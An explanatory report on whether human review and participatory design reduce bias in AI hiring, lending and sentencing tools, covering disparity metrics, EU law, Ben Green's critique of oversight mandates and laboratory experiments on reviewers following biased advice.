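# Human review and participatory design as safeguards against AI bias: the evidence and the known failures

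## What the two safeguards are and how their effect on bias is measured

Employers, courts, banks and public agencies use AI systems to rank or score people, and some of those systems treat certain groups worse than others. Lawmakers and companies repeatedly propose the same two safeguards. Human review puts a person between the system's recommendation and the decision. Participation gives the people who will use the system, or live with its results, a say in how it works. Whether either safeguard reduces bias is an empirical question, and answering it requires some definitions and a little arithmetic.

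Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for depot jobs at a logistics company. A software tool scores and ranks the applications. A recruiter reviews the top of the ranking and approves a shortlist, and she can remove names and add others. While designing the tool, the company met three times with a panel of job seekers to ask what information the tool should use.

The recruiter makes this a *human in the loop* arrangement, in which a person must approve, change or reject the AI recommendation before it takes effect. She is the *reviewer*, as a judge or a caseworker would be in other settings, and any decision she makes that differs from the recommendation is an *override*. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both*, a study of recruiting in Denmark, describe a looser arrangement with a human *on* the loop, who supervises a running system and steps in only when needed, as with industrial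 robots. With the human *out of* the loop, nobody intervenes, which can make sense where people react too slowly, as in collision detection. A supervisor on the loop steps in when something looks wrong, but a single rejection seldom does. Bias tends to show only in the totals, so a reviewer in the loop may also miss it if she sees one file at a time.

*Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) finds three arguments for human review in the literature. A person may catch the system's errors and biases. Only a person can answer for a decision, morally and legally. And a person can take account of circumstances, such as the undiagnosed learning disability behind a student's poor marks. The accountability argument would hold even if the reviewer changed none of the measured outcomes, so it should be kept separate from the question of bias.

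Corrêa and colleagues also list the usual objections that reviewers rely too much on the system or lack the time or knowledge to challenge it. Researchers have named several of these failures. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation when other available information shows that it is wrong, as when the recruiter approves the ranking although the CV in front of her shows that the tool misread it. This leaves the tool's errors in place. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to discount algorithmic advice, especially after seeing it err. The decision then rests on the recruiter's own judgment, which may be more or less biased than the tool. *Selective adherence* means following the advice more readily when it fits one's own stereotypes or preferences, as when the recruiter accepts a man at the top of the list but double-checks a woman there. This can make the outcome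 more biased than the tool's own ranking. *Nominal review* exists on paper, but the reviewer lacks the time, information or authority to change outcomes.

The panel of job seekers is an attempt at *participatory design*, which means designing a system with the people who will use it or be affected by it and giving them some influence over the result. Practice ranges from a single round of interviews to shared control over decisions. *Participation-washing* means presenting a process as participatory when the participants can't change what matters, as would be the case if the company had settled the tool's inputs before the panel met. A *multi-stakeholder process* is less closely tied to any one system. It is a standing or temporary body in which companies, government, civil society and experts jointly draft rules or advice, such as a code of conduct for all hiring tools.

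### Bias in a model and disparity in decisions

Here, a model is biased if it systematically scores members of one group lower than their qualifications warrant. A *disparity* is a difference between groups in how often they receive a decision or suffer an error. Either can occur without the other. A biased score does not affect the shortlist if the recruiter corrects it or the company interviews everybody. An unbiased score can still produce a disparity if fewer women than men in the applicant pool have a qualification that the job needs. Reviewers act on decisions, so researchers who study review mostly measure disparities and then argue about how much of the disparity is justified.

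If the tool shortlists 30 of the 100 men and 21 of the 100 women, the difference in selection rates is 30% − 21% = 9 percentage points, and the ratio is 21 ÷ 30 = 0.70. The two measures can give quite different impressions. Rates of 60% and 51% also differ by 9 points, but their ratio is 0.85. Rates of 3% and 2% differ by only 1 point, but their ratio is 0.67. The difference shows how many people the gap affects, and the ratio shows how large the gap is relative to everyone's chances of selection. Both measures are unstable in small groups. With ten applicants of each sex, shortlisting three men and two women gives a ratio of 0.67, and shortlisting one more woman raises it to 1.

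US agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate as evidence of adverse impact, under the "four-fifths rule", or 80% rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). The tool's ratio of 0.70 is below that threshold. The threshold is a rule of thumb, and Kaya and Bogers, who use it to illustrate their Danish results, warn that it may not suit the EU.

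The rule's legal standing in the United States is also uncertain. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines containing the rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces that law, has been moving to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines. The National Law Review reported a projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Even without the guidelines, employers will still face liability for neutral policies that fall harder on one group, according to the Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026). Researchers can also keep using the ratio, since its calculation doesn't depend on the threshold.

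Now suppose the depot jobs require a heavy-vehicle licence, that 60 of the men and 50 of the women hold one, and that the tool shortlists only licence holders. Among the qualified, the selection rates are 30 ÷ 60 = 50% for men and 21 ÷ 50 = 42% for women. This is *conditioning on qualification*: comparing only people who are alike in what the job needs. In symbols, the ratio becomes

P(selected | woman, qualified) ÷ P(selected | man, qualified) = 0.42 ÷ 0.50 = 0.84.

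If the tool had shortlisted licensed women at the same rate as licensed men, the list would hold 25 women instead of 21. The difference in licences therefore accounts for 5 points of the original 9-point gap but not the other 4, so the disparity is partly justified. Comparing only licence holders also moves the tool from below the 80% line to above it, although its output is the same. If every licence holder deserved a place, the tool's error rates also differ by sex, because it wrongly leaves out 58% of the qualified women and 50% of the qualified men.

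Kaya and Bogers use a conditional measure of this kind. They chose it based on their earlier interviews with job seekers, recruiters and company representatives about what fairness in hiring means. The result depends heavily on who defines "qualified". If the depot staff hardly ever drive, the licence requirement itself needs justifying and no longer excuses the 5-point difference. If the company counts "five years without a career break" as a qualification, conditioning on it will hide a disadvantage to mothers that the raw figures would have shown.

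### People alone, the algorithm alone, and both together

A selection rate after review means little without a *baseline* to compare it with. A study can use either people deciding alone or the algorithm deciding alone as its baseline. The table gives invented selection rates for women at two companies under each baseline and under the reviewed system, with the ratio of each rate to the men's rate. The applicants are equally qualified, and each company selects 30% of its male applicants in all three cases.

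| | Recruiters alone | Tool alone | Tool with a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 27% (0.90) | 21% (0.70) | 24% (0.80) |
| Company B | 21% (0.70) | 27% (0.90) | 24% (0.80) |

Company A can truthfully report both that human review cut the tool's gap from 9 points to 6 and that the gap has doubled, from 3 points to 6, since its recruiters worked without the tool. In Company B, the reviewer doubled the gap that the tool would have left on its own, but the tool and reviewer together are still fairer than the old recruiters were. An auditor who saw only the final shortlists would find 24% and a ratio of exactly 0.80 in both companies, and would pass them both because the ratio is not below four-fifths.

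The right baseline is the tool alone if a company already runs it and is deciding whether to add a reviewer, and the recruiters' current work if the company is deciding whether to buy the tool. Counting overrides can't replace either comparison, because overrides can make outcomes worse, as they did in Company B. A useful study also checks the quality of the shortlist as well as the disparity, since a recruiter who picked names at random would bring the ratio close to 1.

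All three quantities are hard to measure in one workplace. Kaya and Bogers came close with data on 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025 at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Recruiters there saw a list of recommended candidates at the start of each search and could consult it or skip it. Vacancies where they skipped the list stand in for people alone, vacancies where they consulted it stand in for the combination, and the lists themselves stand in for the algorithm alone. However, recruiters chose when to skip the list, often based on the job's industry or how difficult it seemed, so some of the difference between the skipped and consulted groups may come from the jobs. The portal also has no record of whom the employers finally hired, so the study measures which candidates recruiters viewed, clicked and contacted.

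For participatory design, the matching baseline would be the same tool built without the panel. A company has little reason to build that second version, so a panel's effect is harder to isolate than a reviewer's.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed legal duty of human review. The duty applies to "high-risk" systems, and the European Commission's overview of the *AI Act* lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as one. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa have similar but less specific rules, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025).

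*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively and prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it in any particular case and stop it. They must also be able "to remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output ("automation bias" in the article). For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match, with possible exemptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary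 competence, training, authority and support, which on its face rules out nominal review.

Awareness is a modest requirement, though, because a recruiter can know about automation bias and still approve the list. Article 14 also contains no test of whether review reduces a disparity. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the focus on providers for not adequately addressing design and context as causes of over-reliance. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the Act only partly puts its fairness aims into practice. The scholar Ben Green had already doubted in 2022 that oversight laws of this type could work.

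None of this binds the logistics company yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already fall under EU safety law. The stated reasons are delays with technical standards and national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, by October 2026. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems on the market before December 2027 come under the rules only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

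Computing selection rates by ethnicity requires data on ethnicity, which EU law protects as a special category. The same amending law adds Article 4a, which allows providers and deployers to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, under tight safeguards. The article does not require deployers to check for bias.

An older rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, lists the exceptions: explicit consent, necessity for a contract, or authorisation by law, each with safeguards that may include a right to human intervention. Because the right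 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, companies have a reason to involve a person, even one who does very little. The EU's Court of Justice has narrowed this loophole. In a case about the German credit bureau Schufa, it treated the credit score itself as the automated decision where a lender draws strongly on it. The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22, but EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported in March that a draft compromise among the member states had dropped the change.

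The AI Act does little more than encourage participation in design. *Article 95* lists it among the possible contents of voluntary codes of conduct, and Recital 165 also refers to encouraging it "on a voluntary basis". *Article 27* requires public bodies, private providers of public services and certain lenders and insurers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before using it, but under *Recital 96* they "could involve relevant stakeholders" where appropriate. The Act also provides for an advisory forum of industry, academia and civil society, described in *Recital 150*, but the forum advises the authorities on applying the law and does not design systems. Article 26 requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but does not require them to ask for anyone's opinion. The Act did not require the logistics company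 to hold its three meetings with job seekers, and it still will not require such meetings after December 2027.

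## Theory: when a reviewer can correct a biased recommendation

Consider only the qualified applicants in one group. The tool wrongly rejects a share e of them. The reviewer reverses a share d of those errors, so e(1 − d) of the group stays wrongly rejected. The tool correctly accepts the other 1 − e, but the reviewer may turn some of these people down by mistake. If she does so to a share r of them, she adds (1 − e)r to the total. The share of qualified people who end up rejected is therefore

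e(1 − d) + (1 − e)r.

Suppose e is 10% in group A and 20% in group B, and the reviewer never overturns a correct acceptance, so r = 0. If she catches 40% of the errors in both groups, the final rates are 10% × 0.6 = 6% and 20% × 0.6 = 12%. The gap falls from 10 percentage points to 6, but qualified people in group B are still twice as likely to be rejected. If she catches 40% of the errors in group A but only 10% in group B, the rates are 6% and 18%. Both groups do better than under the tool alone, but the gap grows to 12 points. With 40% caught in group A, she would have to catch at least 20% in group B to avoid widening the gap, and 70% to close it.

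Real reviewers also reverse correct decisions. In the last two rows of the table, r is 5%, first in both groups and then only in group B.

| Reviewer | Group A rejected | Group B rejected | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% | 10 | 2.0 |
| d = 40% in both, r = 0 | 6% | 12% | 6 | 2.0 |
| d = 40% in A and 10% in B, r = 0 | 6% | 18% | 12 | 3.0 |
| d = 40% and r = 5% in both | 10.5% | 16% | 5.5 | 1.5 |
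| d = 40% in both, r = 5% in B only | 6% | 16% | 10 | 2.7 |

When d and r are the same in both groups, the gap after review is the tool's gap multiplied by (1 − d − r). Mistaken reversals therefore narrow the gap, because group A has more correct acceptances to reverse. The fourth row has the smallest gap in the table, but group A is worse off than it was with no reviewer. A reviewer who decided by coin toss (d = r = 50%) would remove the gap completely but reject half of the qualified people in each group. But if the mistaken reversals affect only group B, reversing one in 20 of its correct acceptances is enough to restore the full 10-point gap.

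Review reduces wrongful rejections in a group only if ed is greater than (1 − e)r. As tools improve, a reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more correct decisions to overturn by mistake, so d must be larger relative to r. It must be more than four times r when e is 20%, more than nine times when e is 10%, and more than 99 times when e is 1%.

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply signal detection theory, a framework for studying how people tell a signal from noise, to the same problem. They distinguish a reviewer's sensitivity, how well she can detect errors, from her response bias, how readily she reports an error on given evidence. Telling her to be more suspicious would mostly change her response bias, raising both d and r. To raise d without r, she needs greater sensitivity, for example through better information about the case.

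The formula leaves out unqualified people whom the tool or the reviewer accepts. It also assumes there is a place for everyone who deserves one. On a shortlist of fixed length, each person the reviewer adds displaces someone else.

### Why one case cannot show a disparity

The tool wrongly rejects 10 of 100 qualified people from group A and 20 of 100 from group B. At group A's error rate, it would have rejected only 10 of those 20, but nothing in the files shows which 10. A reviewer who opens one of the 20 files sees an application with a low score, much like the rejected applications from group A. She may spot the error and correct it, but she can't learn from one file that such errors are twice as common in group B.

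Keeping a tally would help only slowly. After 20 qualified people from each group, she would expect two wrongful rejections in group A and four in group B, a difference that could easily be chance. With 100 from each group, the 10-point gap is about two standard errors, roughly where statisticians start to take a difference seriously. She would also need to know which of the rejected people were qualified, and if she knew that, she would already have corrected the errors.

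The logistics company's recruiter is in a worse position because she reads only the top of the ranking. She never opens the files of qualified people the tool ranked low, so for them d is zero, however skilled or well-meaning she is.

People affected by bias have similar trouble recognising it. In *Perceiving Subtle Sexism*, Brake uses the psychologists' term "attributional ambiguity" for uncertainty about whether an outcome reflects something about the individual or other people's prejudice. She cites a 1978 study of 400 workers in which men and women reported similar levels of job satisfaction and personal grievance, despite objective evidence of discrimination against the women. Women in such studies often recognise that women as a group face discrimination but deny that they have experienced it themselves.

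Totals help, but how they are presented matters. In *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination*, participants saw the qualifications and salaries of men and women in ten departments of an invented company. They easily noticed when the better-qualified sex in a department earned less, but were less likely to notice discrimination that kept the order within each department intact, such as when better-qualified women earned more than the men but not by as much as they should. A recruiter would presumably notice a strong woman listed just below a weak man sooner than a small reduction in every woman's score. According to *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (2026), stereotypes and the harm done also influence whether people perceive discrimination, through different mechanisms.

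Langer and colleagues point out that someone must also decide what counts as unfair before looking for it, for example whether to compare all applicants or only licence holders.

### How a tool that ignores group membership can increase disparity

The formula treats d and r as fixed, but a reviewer's corrections depend partly on the tool's output. Developers often remove sex or ethnicity from a tool's inputs to guard against bias. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows that this can make decisions more biased when the person using the prediction has biased beliefs.

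In the model, a decision-maker wants to estimate some quantity, such as a person's future performance, as accurately as possible. She has nothing against either of the two groups being compared, but she overestimates the difference between them. The tool shows her an average from past data, and she updates her belief rationally, trusting the average more when it is based on more cases. A "blind" tool gives her one average for both groups combined, while an "aware" tool gives her a separate average for each.

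Suppose men average 71 points on a work test and women 69, but she expects 74 and 66. The blind tool shows 70 for everybody. That agrees with her view of the overall level and contains no information about the difference, so she keeps estimating 74 for men and 66 for women. If it had shown 60, she would have lowered both estimates and kept the 8 points between them. The aware tool shows 71 for men and 69 for women, and the gap in her estimates becomes a weighted average of what she believed and what the data show:

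w × 8 + (1 − w) × 2, where w = σ² ÷ (σ² + ½nτ²).

Here σ² is the variance of individual scores, τ² is the variance of her belief about each group's average (larger if she is less sure), and n is the number of past cases, half from each group. With σ² = 100, τ² = 25 and 24 past cases, w is 0.25 and the gap is 3.5 points. With 800 past cases, the gap is about 2.1 points.

If the company used the tool's numbers directly, the order would reverse, with no gap from the blind tool and a gap of 2 points from the aware one. Removing group information from an automated system also makes its estimates less accurate if the true difference is large enough. For the biased decision-maker, Gillis and colleagues prove that, with enough data, removing group information worsens both disparity and accuracy. The same reasoning applies to close proxies for group membership.

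The proof needs assumptions that may not hold in hiring. The past data must be unbiased. If earlier supervisors marked women down, the aware tool will pass their bias on to the recruiter. The recruiter's own bias must come from a mistaken belief, because better information may not change the decisions of someone who simply prefers men. It must also be possible for data to change her mind. Finally, the model assumes that she considers one case at a time and learns only from the prediction for that case.

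Gillis and colleagues tested the idea on 1,241 online participants, who made 14,248 guesses about other people's scores on a maths test. The test-takers were 207 men and 189 women from an earlier study. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, along with an average score for comparison, and earned more for accurate guesses. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of six versions of that average. It covered all test-takers, those in the same age range, or those with the same age range and education, and in each case included either both genders or only the test-taker's own.

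Participants who saw mixed averages guessed that the women had done worse than the men, when the women had done better. Among those who saw gender-specific averages, the difference in guesses was indistinguishable from zero, whichever comparison group they saw.

The researchers call these results preliminary, and another of their comparisons complicates them. The main figures weight the profiles to match the real test-takers, among whom women were less likely than men to have a four-year degree. When the researchers compared men and women with similar ages and education, participants who saw mixed averages rated men and women about equally, and gender-specific averages increased the difference in ratings. The participants had misunderstood how education relates to scores for men and for women. They had not shown the bias that the model describes, which is underrating women with a given profile.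 The experiment is decent evidence that a blind tool can leave a disparity in place, but weaker evidence for the model's explanation.

### Ben Green's argument against oversight laws

A law can require a reviewer without ensuring anything about d or r. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents and found that their drafters rarely cited evidence that oversight works. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. His argument runs roughly as follows:

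1. Oversight protects people only if reviewers can tell bad recommendations from good ones and override the bad ones.
2. Most of the evidence suggests that they can't do this reliably.
3. Requiring oversight anyway reassures the public and makes flawed tools easier to adopt.
4. It also shifts responsibility from the officials and vendors who chose the tool to the staff who operate it.
5. Legislators should therefore stop relying on human oversight as a remedy for the harms of algorithms.

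Whether reviewers can do the task is an empirical question, and later evidence from experiments and courts bears on it. Green examines each of the three kinds of policy. Restrictions on solely automated decisions share the loophole in Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation and rarely apply in courts and child welfare, where people usually make the final decision already. Discretion lets reviewers correct the tool, but it also leaves room for automation bias, algorithm aversion and their own biases. The policies on meaningful input suggest that reviewers should have the authority to override the tool, understand it and weigh all the relevant information. Judges already have that authority, but explanations of a tool's output can increase people's trust in it even when it is wrong, and automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

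Green's main example of false reassurance is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult the score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green considers this circular, because a score can only improve sentencing by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use it if it may not change any. Similarly, Austria's employment service promoted its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, but defended it to critics as only a "second opinion". An agency that takes both positions can blame the employee who approved a decision if it turns out badly.

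Green accepts that better training and design might help, but he doubts they could fix the underlying problem, which is that agencies adopt a tool because it predicts better than their staff do and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. If using a tool is itself unjust, as critics say of police facial recognition, correcting every error would only make the tool harder to oppose.

He proposes *institutional oversight* instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to publish a written justification showing that the use crosses no red line and that the tool suits the decision. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the tool is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If it needs little discretion and the tool is trustworthy, the algorithm can largely make the decision. In mixed cases, people should decide alone unless research shows that the tool helps them. An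 agency that plans to rely on reviewers would first have to test them with the tool, ideally starting with laypeople and then moving to practitioners. The public or an accountable body would then approve or reject the plan, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, does with surveillance technology. After adoption, the agency would track overrides and check them for racial disparities, which no single file can reveal.

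This puts the burden of proof on the agency that wants the algorithm, with human decisions as the default. That default is good where staff are fairer than the tool. In Company B from the earlier example, the tool was fairer than the recruiters, so a slow approval process would prolong the larger disparity. Green notes that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still reform its procedures in other ways, but those reforms would not happen automatically.

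### What a reviewer can add

The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) agrees with Green that adding a person alone is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes. But it says the failures often result from poor implementation or from reviewers' lack of control over the system, both of which organisations can address.

Reviewers can also improve the results of a tool that outperforms them, if they know when to intervene. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* argues that people can't check such a tool, using the example of an imaginary system that diagnoses 90% of cases correctly and is reviewed by doctors who manage 80%. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses and the doctors' errors are unrelated to the system's. In 100 cases, a doctor who always imposed her own view would correct eight of the system's 10 errors but spoil 18 of its 90 correct diagnoses, lowering accuracy to 80%. But she might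 intervene only when she had information the system lacked, such as a symptom the patient mentioned in conversation. If she then corrected four errors and spoiled one correct diagnosis, accuracy would rise to 93%, although she would still be the worse diagnostician overall.

This kind of private information is the best reason to expect a reviewer to reduce bias. The depot recruiter might learn from a phone call that an applicant holds a foreign heavy-vehicle licence the tool failed to recognise. If such licences are more common in the group that the tool underrates, her corrections will raise d where e is highest and so narrow the gap. If they are more common in the other group, the gap may widen. She may also mistake a stereotype for private information, which matters for studies of judges' private information.

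Discretion is valuable because caseworkers and judges have to treat people consistently while responding to individual circumstances, and no formula settles every conflict between those aims. Green accepts this, so he would keep algorithms out of the decisions that need the most judgment. But a caseworker who is free to make exceptions for families in difficulty can also make them mainly for families like her own.

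A reviewer can also make a decision contestable. When a rejected applicant points out a mistake, the reviewer doesn't have to search hundreds of files for it, so d can rise without r rising as much. Green objects that this leaves people the decision has already harmed to challenge the errors, and many of them lack the means or knowledge to appeal. Appeals could also increase a disparity. If people in group A appeal more often than people in group B, the reviewer could correct 40% of the errors in one group and 10% in the other, even while treating every appeal fairly.

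The argument from accountability holds only if the reviewer can reasonably answer for the outcome. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. To reduce the risk effectively, she also needs fitting intentions. They caution against reading their account as a definition of legal responsibility.

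Causal power means that the reviewer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. For a tool that ranks university applicants, the power to disregard a recommendation might be enough. An override that colleagues ignore by default would be only a "pseudo-option" and would not change the tool's error rate. Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise the risk and what would reduce it. For a disparity between groups, she would have to know the results for each group. Self-control means being able to choose an action and carry it through, which exhaustion or very dull monitoring work can undermine.

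A reviewer with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and deliberately overrides high rankings for people of colour. He may have the power, knowledge and self-control he needs, but he uses them to raise r for one group. A more ordinary problem arises when a hiring manager must both correct unfairness and invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if correcting unfairness means inviting people who look weaker on paper. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research on work design, suggests that motivating work can encourage better intentions, though designers may be unable to stop a reviewer who means harm.

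If Sterz and colleagues are right, an agency can't create accountability by putting a powerless employee's name on a decision. Holding a capable reviewer accountable can also discourage her from correcting errors. If she must file a report after every override, she may let a known error stand because she doubts she could justify the change.

The conditions are more useful for explaining why a review failed than for predicting whether one will succeed, because causal power and knowledge must be "sufficient" and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough in a given setting. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) uses a standard that is easier to measure. It judges oversight by whether it makes harms less likely and less severe, including harms that the reviewers introduce. A conscientious reviewer with full authority would fail that standard if her mistaken reversals did more harm than her corrections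 prevented.

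## Laboratory experiments on biased advice

In an experiment, unlike in the Danish recruitment study, researchers can randomly assign people to get biased advice, get fair advice or work alone. They also know how biased the advice is, so they can compare reviewed decisions with both baselines. Two recent experiments did this and found nearly opposite results. In one, hiring and lending professionals mostly disregarded the AI's advice. In the other, online participants usually followed it, even when the AI recommended candidates of only one race.

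### Hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) ran the first experiment for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, and reported it in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. They wanted professionals to judge real people whose results were already known, so they first collected those results.

In February 2023, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. The "job" was to add up sets of four one-digit numbers for five minutes, and the average applicant got 61 sums right. For the "loan", a lender provided 100 points, which an investment would turn into 300, and each applicant decided how much to repay. Applicants could keep everything, but they repaid 108 points on average.

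The researchers then trained four random forests, models that combine the votes of many simple decision trees, to predict which applicants were in the top 30%. Hiring and lending each had a discriminatory and a fair version. The discriminatory AI used age, education, income, gender, nationality and a score for self-reported motivation and confidence. The fair AI used the same data without gender and nationality. The researchers had first tried to keep both characteristics and correct for them by reweighting the training data, but they could not protect both at once. Removing gender and nationality reduced accuracy from about 91% to 84.5%.

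In both hiring and lending, the discriminatory AI gave men much better grades than women and Germans slightly better grades than Italians. It may not have underrated qualified women, since its higher accuracy suggests that gender and nationality helped predict how these applicants performed. But the researchers had no separate test set, so part of that gain in accuracy may not be real.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. The researchers randomly assigned 460 of them to work without AI, 474 to work with the fair AI and 477 to work with the discriminatory one. All of them saw each applicant's characteristics, and those with an AI also saw a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade. The researchers told those with an AI which kind they had, and warned the discriminatory group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Everyone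 earned money according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

Without AI, men were at a disadvantage. When choosing between a woman and a man who were otherwise alike, the professionals chose the woman about 54% of the time, although 51% of them had said beforehand that they preferred male applicants. With the fair AI, this gap disappeared. Accounts of the discriminatory AI's effect differ. According to the report's summary and *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a 2024 conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, it introduced a bias against women. The report's detailed results show that men's overall disadvantage shrank, and that among male professionals it turned into a disadvantage for women.

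The discriminatory AI reduced Italian applicants' chances. German professionals favoured Germans when working alone, and the fair AI did not change that. This fits the theory of Gillis and colleagues, in which a tool that ignores group membership does not change the user's beliefs about those groups. The disappearance of the gender gap fits the theory less well.

The researchers also looked for a subtler danger, taken from a 2023 paper by the economist T. A. Khan, that better information can help a prejudiced employer discriminate more precisely. Suppose a woman would produce 7 units of work and a man 6, but the employer hires a woman only if she is at least 2 units better. An accurate, unbiased AI shows 7 and 6, so the man gets the job. Without the AI, the employer has to guess roughly, and might put the woman at 8 and the man at 5, in which case she gets the job.

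Professionals who said they preferred women or Italians chose them more often, and this relationship was about equally strong with the fair AI, the discriminatory AI and no AI. Their preferences and the advice each affected the decision, but neither amplified the other's effect.

This result also weakens the conference paper's claim that professionals followed the discriminatory AI more often when it shared their preferences. An employer who prefers men will often agree with an AI that prefers men, even if he never looks at its advice. Selective adherence would mean that the advice has a larger effect on his decisions when it matches his preferences. There is some evidence of this for gender, because the discriminatory AI influenced male professionals more than female ones. The report is inconsistent about nationality, describing the larger effect once among Italian professionals and once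 among German ones.

### What 55% agreement means

The abstract for a talk on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes*, says that the professionals followed AI advice in 55% of cases. They were choosing between two applicants, so random choices would have matched the advice 50% of the time. In the full report, the 55% applies to the strongest recommendations, where the two applicants' overall grades were furthest apart, rather than to all decisions.

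Suppose a professional copies the AI in a share f of decisions. In the rest she decides for herself, and happens to agree with it at a rate a. Total agreement is then

f + (1 − f)a.

If a professional would have agreed with the AI 50% of the time without seeing its advice, agreement of 55% means that she copied one recommendation in ten. If she would have agreed 52% of the time anyway, she copied only about 6% of them. Gaudeul and colleagues do not report how often professionals who never saw the advice agreed with the AI. The rate was probably close to 50%, because the applicants these professionals picked did no better than random picks, while the AI's choices did better. The regressions show that a better grade from the AI raised an applicant's chances even after accounting for the applicant's characteristics, so the advice had some effect. But EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024),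 an article by the unit behind the study, describes the result better than the abstract does when it says that the professionals "largely ignored AI advice".

Ignoring the AI cost participants little money. Hiring professionals with the discriminatory AI chose applicants who averaged about 60 correct sums, while the applicants the AI recommended averaged about 65. At 4 points per sum and 4.3 cents per point, following every recommendation would have earned the professionals roughly 84 cents more. With the fair AI, the difference was about 22 cents. A company that loses thousands of euros on a bad hire, or a manager who has to explain why she rejected the system's advice, has stronger reasons to follow it.

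The warning about discrimination made surprisingly little difference. Professionals followed the two AIs at similar rates and rated them as equally fair. Their self-reported reliance on the AI did not predict how often they followed it, so surveying reviewers would be a poor way to audit their behaviour. The 13 professionals interviewed later generally put their employer's perspective ahead of challenging its norms. They also wanted feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well, which neither the experiment nor, apparently, their usual work provided.

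### Copying racial preferences in résumé screening

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found far more copying. The researchers recruited Americans online and analysed 1,526 résumé-screening scenarios from 528 people. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic (always the same group for a given participant), and the fifth was clearly unqualified. The main comparison used only men's résumés.

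The researchers generated work histories with ChatGPT and had 40 other people rate them, then used the four most similar in quality for each job. Names and memberships of student or cultural associations indicated race. Eight of the 16 jobs were high-paid, such as sales engineer and nurse practitioner, and eight were low-paid, such as housekeeper and usher.

Participants first chose without AI. In the next three scenarios, they saw neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations in random order. The researchers simulated these recommendations, which let them test bias in both directions. Neutral advice recommended one White and one non-White candidate. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. For moderate bias, the researchers measured how often three real language models preferred White candidates, then tested those rates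 and the same rates in favor of non-White candidates.

Each participant had to choose three of the four qualified candidates, so they always chose two from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often the researchers' statistical model estimates that participants chose two White candidates, alongside how often the AI favoured White candidates.

| Advice | High-paid jobs: AI | High-paid jobs: people | Low-paid jobs: AI | Low-paid jobs: people |
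|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate, favouring White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate, favouring non-White candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe, favouring White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe, favouring non-White candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

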